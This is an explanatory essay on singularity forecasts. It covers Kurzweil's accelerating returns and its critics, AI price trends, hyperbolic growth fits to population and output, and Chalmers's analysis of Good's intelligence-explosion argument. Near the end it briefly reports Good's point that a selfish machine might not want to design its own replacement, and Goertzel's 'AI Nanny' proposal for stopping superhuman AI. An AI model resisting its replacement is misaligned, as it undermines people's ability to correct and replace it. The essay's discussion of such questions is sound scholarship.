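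Kurzweil accepts that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and his preferred source for the "software of intelligence" is the brain. Researchers would slice and scan a frozen brain, or by about 2030 send billions of blood-cell-sized robots through the capillaries of a living one to record its connections up close. They would then work out the methods that each region uses and rebuild them in electronics. As evidence that this can work, he cites researcher Lloyd Watts's model of part of the human auditory system, which locates and identifies sounds in real time. Efficient simulations of this kind need about a thousandth of the computing that the neurons they replace could theoretically perform.

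Watts's model shows that researchers can turn knowledge of one brain region into working software. But hearing is an early stage of processing, and scientists can check a model of it against known sounds. Kurzweil expects researchers to model the rest of the brain in the same way because the resolution of scanners is improving exponentially. Sharper scans provide more data about the brain, but they do not necessarily explain how it works.

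Kurzweil says that once a machine reaches human level, it will "necessarily soar past it". Electronic circuits are millions of times faster than neurons, and machines can copy what they learn to one another. His team spent years teaching one computer to recognise continuous speech, but any other computer could then load the result in seconds.

### Milestones and S-curves

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil extends the evidence from computers to the whole history of life and technology. He plots milestones such as the first cells, the first humans and the invention of printing, with the time since each event on the horizontal axis and the time from that event to the next on the vertical axis. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line, so the gaps between milestones seem to shrink steadily towards the present.

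Critics objected that people list more events from recent times because they remember them better. Kurzweil replied by plotting milestones from fifteen lists by different thinkers and from reference works, and these also fell near a line. This answers the suspicion that he had picked events to fit his argument, but it does not remove the bias toward recent events, because fifteen modern authors can all know more about the last century than about the tenth.

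This effect alone could produce a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Suppose someone names one event from each of 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. The gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years, which form a straight line on those axes. A medieval scholar who remembered history in this way would have drawn the same line, ending in the Middle Ages. The line also doesn't fit Kurzweil's law, which describes exponential or double exponential growth. Gaps that shrink in proportion to the time remaining fall to zero at a definite date, which is hyperbolic growth.

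Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had collected many of these lists, drew the opposite conclusion from them. In 2002 he fitted both an exponential curve and an S-curve to the milestones and preferred the S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. His fit put the period of fastest change at about the time he was writing, so he expected change to slow down. The two curves are easy to mistake for each other in their early stages, because the first half of an S-curve looks very much like an exponential. But Modis's forecast relies on the same milestones as Kurzweil's, and if recent events are over-represented in the lists, neither curve is much use for predicting the future.

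Kurzweil accepts that growth within each computing paradigm eventually levels off in an S-curve, much as rabbits that reach a new continent multiply exponentially until they run out of food. He argues that a new paradigm then begins its own S-curve, and that the successive curves together form a long-run exponential trend. This process draws on the growing stock of methods and the variety of the environment, which he considers nearly unlimited, unlike the rabbits' food.

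A series of S-curves produces exponential growth only if the curves have the right heights and spacing. If every paradigm makes computing a thousand times cheaper and lasts twenty years, the long-run trend is exponential. If the next paradigm brings only a hundredfold gain over the same period and the one after that only tenfold, the trend flattens, even though new paradigms still arrive on schedule. Kurzweil's history shows that new paradigms came soon enough in the twentieth century, but his mechanism doesn't determine how large a gain the next one will bring.

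### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged the step from hardware to intelligence in the magazine *Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. They argued that this software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 because the science had barely begun and would have to speed up enormously.

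They called the main obstacle the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the brain's structure gets harder to understand as scientists learn more, because a closer look reveals more variation among neurons. They also doubted that a complete map of the brain would be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports that they compared such a map to a full diagram of a bird's anatomy, which would not show an engineer how the parts work together in flight.

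The complexity brake contradicts the second assumption of Kurzweil's model, that knowledge grows in proportion to the power of the tools. Allen and Greaves argue that in brain science the difficulty grows too, perhaps faster.

Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds*, complaining that Allen borrowed the title of the 2005 book but cited only the 2001 essay and answered none of the book's arguments. That complaint may be fair, but it does not address the difficulty of understanding the brain.

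Kurzweil (2020) gives a better answer in *celebrating*, a collection of his essays, where he argues that the brain's design cannot be more complex than the genome that specifies it. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes but is highly repetitive, and he says it compresses to about 23 million, a small fraction of the size of Microsoft Word. The adult brain holds far more information, which he attributes to random wiring and learning.

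If this is right, it limits how much design information scientists have to find, but it does not show how hard that information is to find or understand. A short computer program can behave in ways that nobody could work out by watching it run, and the genome acts only through the machinery of living cells, which scientists would also have to understand.

The argument about brain science has become less important because engineers built today's leading AI systems without a detailed theory of the brain. Of the three routes Allen and Greaves listed, this is closest to creating something from scratch. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but it did not hold back AI in the way they expected. Kurzweil ranked copying the brain as the "most compelling" route, so he was wrong about the order. But his 2001 essay also proposed training large neural networks and having computers read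 all of the world's literature, which is roughly how companies now build language models.

### What prices have done since

Under the 2001 curve, the computing power a dollar buys would have increased about 475,000-fold between 2005 and 2024. According to David Honigmann's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a dollar bought about 12 million computations per second in 2005 and about 48 billion when the book appeared in 2024. This is a 4,000-fold increase, or one doubling every 19 months.

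Computing therefore kept getting exponentially cheaper, as the simpler version of the law predicts, but by Kurzweil's own figures the doubling time lengthened from about a year in 2000 to more than a year and a half. So the double exponential, which requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, has failed for computing, the technology that suggested it. At the 2024 price, $1,000 buys about one four-hundredth of the computing power he estimated for the brain.

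AI has become cheaper much faster than the chips it runs on. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five AI benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that this cost fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

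Roodman and Bye also compare this fall in price with that of other technologies, saying, for example, that AI is getting cheaper six times faster than computing and 18 times faster than lithium batteries. These ratios make sense only as comparisons of compound rates, and the table converts them on that basis.

| Technology | Approximate fall in price per year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
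| AI at a given benchmark score | 92% | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 47% | 13 months |
| Computing | 35% | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 13% | 5 years |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 5% | 15 years |

The figure for computing matches the one from Kurzweil's book. The table supports his view that exponential improvement is common and not confined to chips. But AI prices fall more than fifty times as fast as electricity prices did, and the law gives no way to predict where in this range a technology will be. A forecaster has to measure each trend separately, and then the law adds little beyond the expectation that the trend will continue.

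The price of AI does not show the double exponential pattern either. Rougher evidence suggests it has fallen at a roughly constant rate since late 2021. For any single level of performance, the price falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. This looks like Kurzweil's picture, in which older methods mature while new ones take over, although Roodman and Bye suggest a simpler cause, that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

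Five years is a short record, and benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what useful work costs. Other researchers' estimates range from about threefold to as much as a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the method. Because the measure tracks the price of abilities that AI already has, it does not show how quickly new ones arrive.

Kurzweil's assumption that spending on computation would grow exponentially looks sound. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But in Kurzweil's model, the percentage rate at which computing improves should rise in proportion to such spending. Two decades of growing computer use before the recent surge did not shorten the doubling time, though the surge itself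 may be too new to have affected chip prices.

### Cheap computing and the rest of the economy

Even a reliable law about computing would leave open how far cheaper computing changes everything else. The Australian economist John Quiggin raised this problem in *Singularity draft review* (2005), his review of Kurzweil's book. He argued that technological change outside computing and communications had "slowed to a crawl". He noted that his copy of the book took six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship, that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and that biotechnology had produced nothing to compare with penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

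Kurzweil claims that the law applies to all technology. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) lists exponential trends in communications, brain scanning, genome scanning and miniaturisation, all of which involve handling information or making things smaller. According to Quiggin, the usual reply to the objection that cars are still slow is that this will not matter once people can transmit their minds at the speed of light or assemble goods from atoms wherever they want them. This reply relies on predicted technologies and does not address the evidence about present ones.

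Quiggin did take the trend in computing seriously, and asked what would happen if its price fell a thousandfold. Computers might keep doing much the same things at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to growth would fade. Or digital methods might take over one activity after another, and each would then improve at the pace of computing. Communications had already made this change. Its productivity had grown by 4 or 5% a year for decades, but around 1990 the growth rate jumped to about 70% a year for anything that could be sent digitally.

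Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly people respond when its price falls. If the elasticity is exactly one, halving the price doubles the amount people buy, so total spending stays the same. If it is 1.2, a thousandfold fall in price would make spending on computing four times as high, while at 0.8 the same fall would cut spending to a quarter. Quiggin calls this a knife-edge because the economy keeps growing at its usual 3% or so only if the elasticity stays very close to one.

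He suggested that it might stay there because, in problems like weather forecasting, each equal gain in accuracy requires many times more computing power, so exponentially cheaper computing brings only steady improvement. Vinge described software in the same way in his counterpoint to Moore's law. In 2005 Quiggin judged the elasticity to be slightly above one. He was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but he thought that even a small chance of such rapid growth was worth planning for.

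Quiggin (2012) saw little need to change his review when he reposted it in *Singularity review repost*. He published it again in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, saying that it had anticipated nearly all of the claims in the current debate about AI and growth (Quiggin, 2026). The new title overstates the argument, since elasticity determines how far cheap computing spreads through the economy, not when machines will surpass people.

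*The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), a further repost in November, applies the test to AI directly. Quiggin expects AI to grow so fast that it takes over the economy if superintelligent agents arrive, but he expects most of the money now going into data centres to be lost if AI transforms only some fields, such as coding and mathematics. Epoch's figures seem to favour an elasticity above one, because Anthropic's spending on computing rose fourfold a year while the price of a given AI ability fell 13-fold. But a developer's spending partly reflects what investors hope customers will buy later. Quiggin points to signs that customers' spending on AI has stopped growing and finds the more limited outcome "a bit more plausible", though he adds that nobody can tell for sure.

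## Growth that reaches infinity at a date, and the attempt to find it in history

Kurzweil's curves, including the double exponential one, have a finite value in every year, so their mathematics doesn't single out 2045 or any other date. A hyperbolic curve, by contrast, reaches infinity at a specific date. Since 1960, several researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to world population, economic output or lists of historical milestones, and the dates at which their curves reach infinity range from 2004 to 2052.

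### Where the date comes from

Suppose x is the size of something that grows, such as a population, and that

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e).

Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^e. If e is zero, the growth rate is constant at k, so growth is exponential. If e is above zero, the growth rate rises as x grows.

To find x at a later time, collect the x terms on one side and integrate from the start, when x = x₀. The result is

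1/x^e = 1/x₀^e − e·k·t.

The right side falls in a straight line as time passes, and it reaches zero when

t = 1/(e·k·x₀^e).

At that moment 1/x^e is zero, so x must be infinite. Any e above zero gives such a date, however small e is.

If e = 1, k = 0.02 per year and x₀ = 1, growth starts at 2% a year. The solution is 1/x = 1 − 0.02t, which reaches zero in year 50, so x goes to infinity as that year approaches.

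| Year | Hyperbolic x | Its growth rate at that moment | Steady 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 4% | 1.6 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 8% | 2.1 |
| 43.75 | 8 | 16% | 2.4 |
| 50 | infinite | infinite | 2.7 |

A quantity that grows at a steady 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so nearly all of the growth comes at the very end. *Against the singularity hypothesis* discusses a model of Bostrom's in which a machine's intelligence takes 7.5 months to double, but has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and is infinite at 18.

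The date depends heavily on e. With e = 0.1 and the same starting growth rate, the first doubling takes 33.5 years, almost the same as under steady growth, but growth reaches infinity in year 500 instead of year 50. A forecaster who has seen only one or two doublings could easily get the date wrong by centuries.

The formula also helps in judging forecasts, because the time left until infinity is always 1/(e × the current growth rate). In the example, when growth has reached 8% a year, 12.5 years remain.

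### The speed explosion

The speed explosion, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, is the case e = 1. Yudkowsky's 1996 version reaches infinity after four years. Solomonoff had already derived growth that reaches infinity in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), without a series of halving intervals.

Solomonoff let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and p the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. He assumed that the community grows at the rate R·p, where R is yearly spending on AI researchers, and that p improves at a percentage rate proportional to c. He set the constant, A, so that human researchers alone would double p every four years. Together these assumptions give

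dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and the equation behaves like the e = 1 example. If R is 1, meaning that a year's budget at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, c reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting spending a hundredfold delays the date by only about 17 years, because falling computing prices soon make up for the smaller budget.

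Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that such infinities in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid as the date approaches. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, which had so far required a succession of radically new technologies. He still considered growth of at least a hundredfold very likely within the 11 years.

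People on the Extropians' email list objected to Yudkowsky's version within days. Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and asked for a more detailed argument that the doublings would happen. Leitl (1996) expected chip-making to run into physical limits, after which progress would have to wait for nanotechnology.

Leitl's objection points to the assumption that a doubling requires only the designers' thinking time. Suppose each doubling also needs six months in a factory that never speeds up. Then no doubling can take less than six months, and growth ends up exponential however fast the designers think.

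A delay doesn't always slow growth that much. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply the same growth equation to AI software that improves itself. They prove that any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it in research prevents growth from reaching infinity at a finite date. Growth is then double exponential, because the number of doublings so far is multiplied by a constant factor with each delay. The factory limits how many doublings fit into a year, whereas in their model the improvements that arrive after each delay can keep getting larger.

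### What a formula with an infinity can indicate

Physics rules out a literal infinity well before the date. In the worked example, the thirty-fifth doubling takes less than a twentieth of a second, less time than light needs to travel halfway round the Earth. No economy or research community spread over the planet could double that fast, because its members could not exchange messages in that time.

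In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) attributes the infinity partly to the use of calculus, which treats innovation as infinitely many tiny steps that spread around the world instantly. Real inventions take time to adopt. When the same equation is calculated in finite steps, it produces enormous numbers but never infinity.

The formula can still indicate that a pattern of growth must end before a certain date. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Roodman quotes, compare the infinity to the critical point at which a material changes phase. They say that such points "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

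But the equation doesn't show what kind of change to expect. Growth could level off, settle at a much higher rate or collapse. When Roodman added natural resources to a simulated economy, growth took off and used up the resources, and then the economy crashed.

The date is uncertain even if the equation is right. Li and colleagues model progress as improvements that arrive at random moments rather than smoothly. They find that the uncertainty, as a percentage of the time remaining, does not shrink as the date gets closer, so a forecast made one year ahead may be off by the same percentage as one made ten years ahead.

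An observer would also recognise the acceleration late. Suppose e is 0.39, a value that Li and colleagues use only for illustration, and each improvement makes the software 10% better. By their formula, even an observer who knew the starting rate exactly would need about 29 improvements to tell acceleration from steady progress with a 5% error rate. By then the software would be 16 times as good, and about two-thirds of the time to infinity would have passed.

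### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They argued that in most species, a larger population means more competition for food, which slows growth. But people can communicate, so a larger human population might cooperate better against nature and grow faster. In the equation above, that means e is greater than zero.

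They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (years left until 2026.87)^0.99,

which corresponds to an e of about 1. Its typical error was about 7%. The authors calculated that with the formula and the population figures of his day, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

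They were probably not serious about the exact day. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster did not expect a doomsday in 2026 and was more interested in how a society regulates itself. Von Foerster's paper calls for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to keep the population steady. In 1960 that would have meant halving the birth rate, to a little more than two children per family.

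According to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026.* (Shendruk, 2026), the formula had population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. It gives about 205 billion people at the start of 2026, when the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

Yet the formula's totals stayed close to the actual population for more than thirty years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was slightly ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The formula's growth rate was wrong much earlier. Roodman says that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula predicted only about 1.7%. Population therefore ran ahead for a while, and the formula's total took decades to catch up. By 1994 the formula predicted growth of 3% a year, which world population has never reached. Judged by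 the totals alone, the formula still seemed to work for about 25 years after the growth rate peaked.

The acceleration stopped because people had fewer children. Women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s, according to UN figures in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The birth rate fell by about half, as the 1960 paper had recommended, but Cohen attributes this to people choosing smaller families, which the formula did not allow for. The UN projected in 2024 that population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026).

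*Against the singularity hypothesis* treats this as a warning that advocates of a singularity must explain why rapid growth would continue, not just extend the curve. The warning is fair, but the failure shows only that this particular feedback loop stopped. It stopped because fertility fell, which has no obvious equivalent in machines.

### Later attempts

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the curve a better theoretical basis. For most of history, people lived close to subsistence, so better technology led to more people rather than richer ones. More people had more ideas, which everyone could then use. Kremer tested this with population estimates going back a million years. He compared the growth rate in each interval with the size of the population, rather than fitting a curve to the totals. Roodman reports that this gave an e of 1.22 for the period up to 1960.

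Kremer was testing a theory of growth, but his result implies a date at which population would become infinite. If population was growing at about 2% a year in 1960, an e of 1.22 puts that date about 41 years later, in 2001. The estimate leaves out the years after 1960, when fertility began to fall worldwide. Roodman also criticises the method for ignoring how a shock such as an epidemic affects later growth.

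*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) proposed that world output had grown through a series of exponential modes instead of along a hyperbola. Hanson used 54 estimates of output over two million years, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. The best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, while a combination of three exponential modes had an average error of 1.7%. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode, and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode.

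On this view, growth stays at one rate for a long time and then jumps to another more than a hundred times faster, rather than accelerating smoothly. Hanson thought another jump of similar size might occur within a century, after which output would double about every two weeks. A later version of his abstract gives the new doubling time in days. In this model, output reaches infinity only if the jumps keep coming.

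Two jumps between economic modes are very little evidence from which to predict a third. Hanson adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, but that isn't a measure of output. His method for timing the next jump also gave two estimates, 1976 and 1996, and both years had passed when he revised the paper. Hanson also expected growth within the industrial mode to speed up. He explained the doubling time of about 15 years at the time as a stage in a slow transition towards 6.3 years, with the midpoint in 2020. But according to Roodman, world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, so growth had slowed.

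In 2001, Johansen and Sornette fitted versions of the hyperbola to population and output, and put the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years. They expected a change of regime rather than infinite growth. This makes their forecast more plausible but also very hard to refute, because a boom, a collapse and a gradual slowdown would all count as one.

In 2018 Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run history, fitted curves to lists of milestones. Kurzweil's own list, which he had plotted to support exponential growth, fitted a hyperbola that reaches infinity in about 2029. A separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov gave about 2027. Korotayev thought the pace of change would begin to slow around then, and did not conclude that a singularity was coming. Such lists are poor evidence for either interpretation because they are biased towards recent events.

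### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman made the most careful attempt, while working for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. His main series runs from 10,000 BC, when he estimates world output at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was about $74 trillion. He added random shocks to the growth equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention could change the later path of growth. In one simulated history, growth explodes before 3000 BC, and in others it has still not exploded by AD 5000.

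Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make the infinity merely possible, but his fitted model makes it nearly certain. It gives an e of 0.55 and a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. This range is calculated on the assumption that the equation has the right form, so it leaves out the biggest uncertainty, whether the equation still applies.

Standard economics gives some support for the equation. Roodman imagines an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each input grows from two units to six, and output rises ninefold to 36. The next round multiplies output by 49. Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology and the workforce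 grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. The economist Robert Solow, whose growth model makes that assumption, joked about theories in which a quantity will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

Roodman also tested whether his model would have predicted the Industrial Revolution. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated futures. The model also underestimated growth up to 1870 and again up to 1913, and it has overestimated growth since 1990. It therefore fits the overall trend well, but doesn't capture the largest acceleration in the record or the steadier growth that followed.

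The table compares the hyperbolic fits.

| Fit | Data | Date of infinity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | Population, AD 1 to 1958 | 2026 | Fertility fell |
| Kremer | Population, 1 million BC to 1960 | About 2001, if extended | Estimate leaves out the slowdown |
| Hanson, for comparison with growth modes | Output, 2 million BC to about 2000 | 2004 | Fits much worse than growth modes |
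| Johansen and Sornette | Population and output | 2052 | Almost any change would confirm it |
| Korotayev | Two lists of milestones | 2027 and 2029 | People remember recent events better |
| Roodman | Output, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2047 | Overestimates growth since 1990 |

### Old data and the recent slowdown

These fits support each other less than they seem to, because they share much of their data. De Long built his output series from population estimates that Kremer had also used. Hanson then used De Long's series, as did Johansen and Sornette. Output estimates for years before about 1800 are mostly population multiplied by a subsistence income, so they hardly count as separate evidence. The historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled many of the population figures, admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

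Because the early figures are uncertain, the same history can be interpreted in very different ways. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) plots one divided by world output, which should fall in a straight line if e is 1. It finds such a line from AD 1000 to 1955 and concludes that the Industrial Revolution did not change the trajectory. But the estimate for AD 1 is 77% above the fitted curve. The conclusion also conflicts with the result of Roodman's harder test, which was whether data from before the Industrial Revolution would have predicted it. They probably conflict because the paper fitted its curve to the whole period, including the Industrial Revolution.

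*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by about the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate gradually falls. The yearly amount increased in steps around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and stayed roughly constant in between. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds the same additive pattern across countries and periods, and reports that professional forecasts fit it too. Total output can still accelerate when productivity does not, because it also depends on the number of workers and machines. But if these papers are right, ideas alone have not been producing even exponential growth.

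The slowdown since about 1960 is a more serious problem for the hyperbola than the poor ancient data. On Roodman's fitted line, output should have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019 and by nearly 9% in 2026. Actual growth between 2000 and 2019 averaged 3.7%. With an e of 0.55, that rate implies infinite output in 49 years. If growth stays at 3.7%, the implied date will move one year later each year.

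The best explanation for the slowdown is that higher output stopped increasing the population. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. After fertility fell, extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that when new ideas get harder to find, growth accelerates only if population rises with output. Without that response, even steady exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population, so the lack of acceleration since 1880 is unsurprising. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the same reasoning to explain how output could accelerate for 10,000 years although income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150.

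AI could restore the loop if machines did the research and extra output paid for more machines, as it once fed more people. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion. The historical fits give some reason to think such a loop can produce accelerating growth, but they can't be used to predict when it would happen. Their values of e come from a time when people had all the ideas and each new researcher took about twenty years to raise, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system in minutes.

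## Good's intelligence explosion, premise by premise

For AI to restart the growth loop, machines must be able to improve machines, and Good gave the classic argument that they will. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good 1959) already used the word "explosion" for what would happen once a machine could design a better one. In the 1965 version, a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines. Since people designed this machine, it could design a better one, and its successor could do the same. Chalmers spells out that last step, which Good leaves implicit.

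Good compares his machine with any one person, but whole professions design machines, using tools and knowledge inherited from earlier generations. A machine could therefore beat every individual engineer and still be a worse designer than all of them together. Good also does not say how large each improvement would be. If each machine were one part in a million better than the last, his wording would still be true, but the result would not be an explosion.

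The British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but guessed, without giving a calculation, that one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent.

Good's description of the machine has proved more accurate than his date for it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He expected it to contain a very large artificial neural network, to learn through positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does, and to be very good at ordinary language. Apart from the tiny radio transmitters he suggested for linking the artificial neurons, this describes today's language models fairly well.

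### Three premises and a condition

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as the average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

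| Premise | Claim | Time limit | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | There will be AI | Within centuries | People could emulate the brain |
| Extension | If there is AI, there will be AI+ | Within decades of AI | People can improve the methods that produce AI |
| Amplification | If there is AI+, there will be AI++ | Within decades of AI+ | More intelligent systems are proportionately better designers |

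If all three premises are true, superintelligence will arrive within centuries. Chalmers chose generous time limits to make the premises easier to accept. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

The time limits still matter. Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because average IQ scores were already rising by about three points a decade and cultural progress was also adding to human ability. Given enough time, he argued, these trends would produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied in 2012 that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years. He said that might bring people to the level of AI+, but the gain would be far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human.

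Every premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or money, a lack of interest, or a deliberate effort to prevent the work. Inability does not count as a defeater, so if AI+ systems tried to design better machines and failed, the amplification premise would be false. Without this restriction, the argument would amount only to the claim that superintelligence will come unless something stops it.

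Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. Good (1962) had already pointed out one of them, that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. People might also refuse to take the next step. But when Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not block such research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. Vinge had made the same argument about competition.

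The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more elaborate defeater, an "AI Nanny" that would detect and stop attempts to build other superhuman machines until people understood the risks. Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration but doubted it would work. He argued that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of equal intelligence, so by the time it was ready, someone would probably have built a more intelligent machine without the safeguards.

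### Can a machine match a person?

Chalmers bases the equivalence premise mainly on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain in enough detail to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain, like every other organ, appears to consist of parts that interact according to physical laws. People should eventually be able to simulate such a system, and a simulation that behaved like a person would count as AI.

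He also argues from evolution. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck. Anyone who asks about the odds must live where that luck occurred, so the existence of humans is poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. In 2012 Chalmers accepted that the evolutionary argument should be secondary. His "seat-of-the-pants" estimates for emulation were one century to simulate the brain's cells and connections, another for whatever structure remained, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

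Several well-known objections concern what minds are. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection to Good's argument by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. If a machine designs a better machine, the better machine exists whether or not its designer understood anything.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that no computer program can match the human mind. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and they believed that people can see the truth of such statements. Chalmers rejects their reasoning, but points out that an artificial mind need not be a computer program. If the brain uses special quantum processes, as Penrose thinks, engineers might learn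 to use them too. Similarly, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that human skill consists of following explicit rules, but allowed that the brain might be another kind of machine, such as a network of simple connected units.

Selmer Bringsjord raised a related objection in 2012. He argued that people can do things no ordinary computer can, and that an ordinary computer can never create a system in a more powerful computational class than its own. Chalmers replied that computational class is a poor measure of intelligence. Mice, apes and Einstein could all belong to the same class, so that class could also include minds far more intelligent than Einstein's.

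Progress in AI has weakened some of these objections. Dreyfus's criticism of rule-following programs does not apply to today's neural networks. The argument from Gödel's theorem has lost most of its practical force, because ordinary digital computers now run AI systems that prove difficult theorems. A defender can still say that some human insight is beyond any program, but it is hard to see which intellectual work machines would therefore be unable to do. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander had argued that designing a superhuman machine would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers had suggested machine learning as a way around this problem, and it has so far required neither.

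No machine behaviour could answer Searle's objection, so it remains. It matters for whether machines have minds, but it gives no reason to expect them to stop improving.

### Getting past the human level

The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an "extendible method", a way of creating intelligent systems that can easily be improved to create more intelligent ones. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because, as he notes, doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same problem, since a more accurate emulation is more like the original brain, not more intelligent. So the method that best supports his first premise gives little support to the extension premise. Chalmers replies that emulated brains running on fast hardware would help people find an extendible method.

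Machine learning is a better case, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Companies have built today's AI with machine learning and improved it in both ways, so the extension premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

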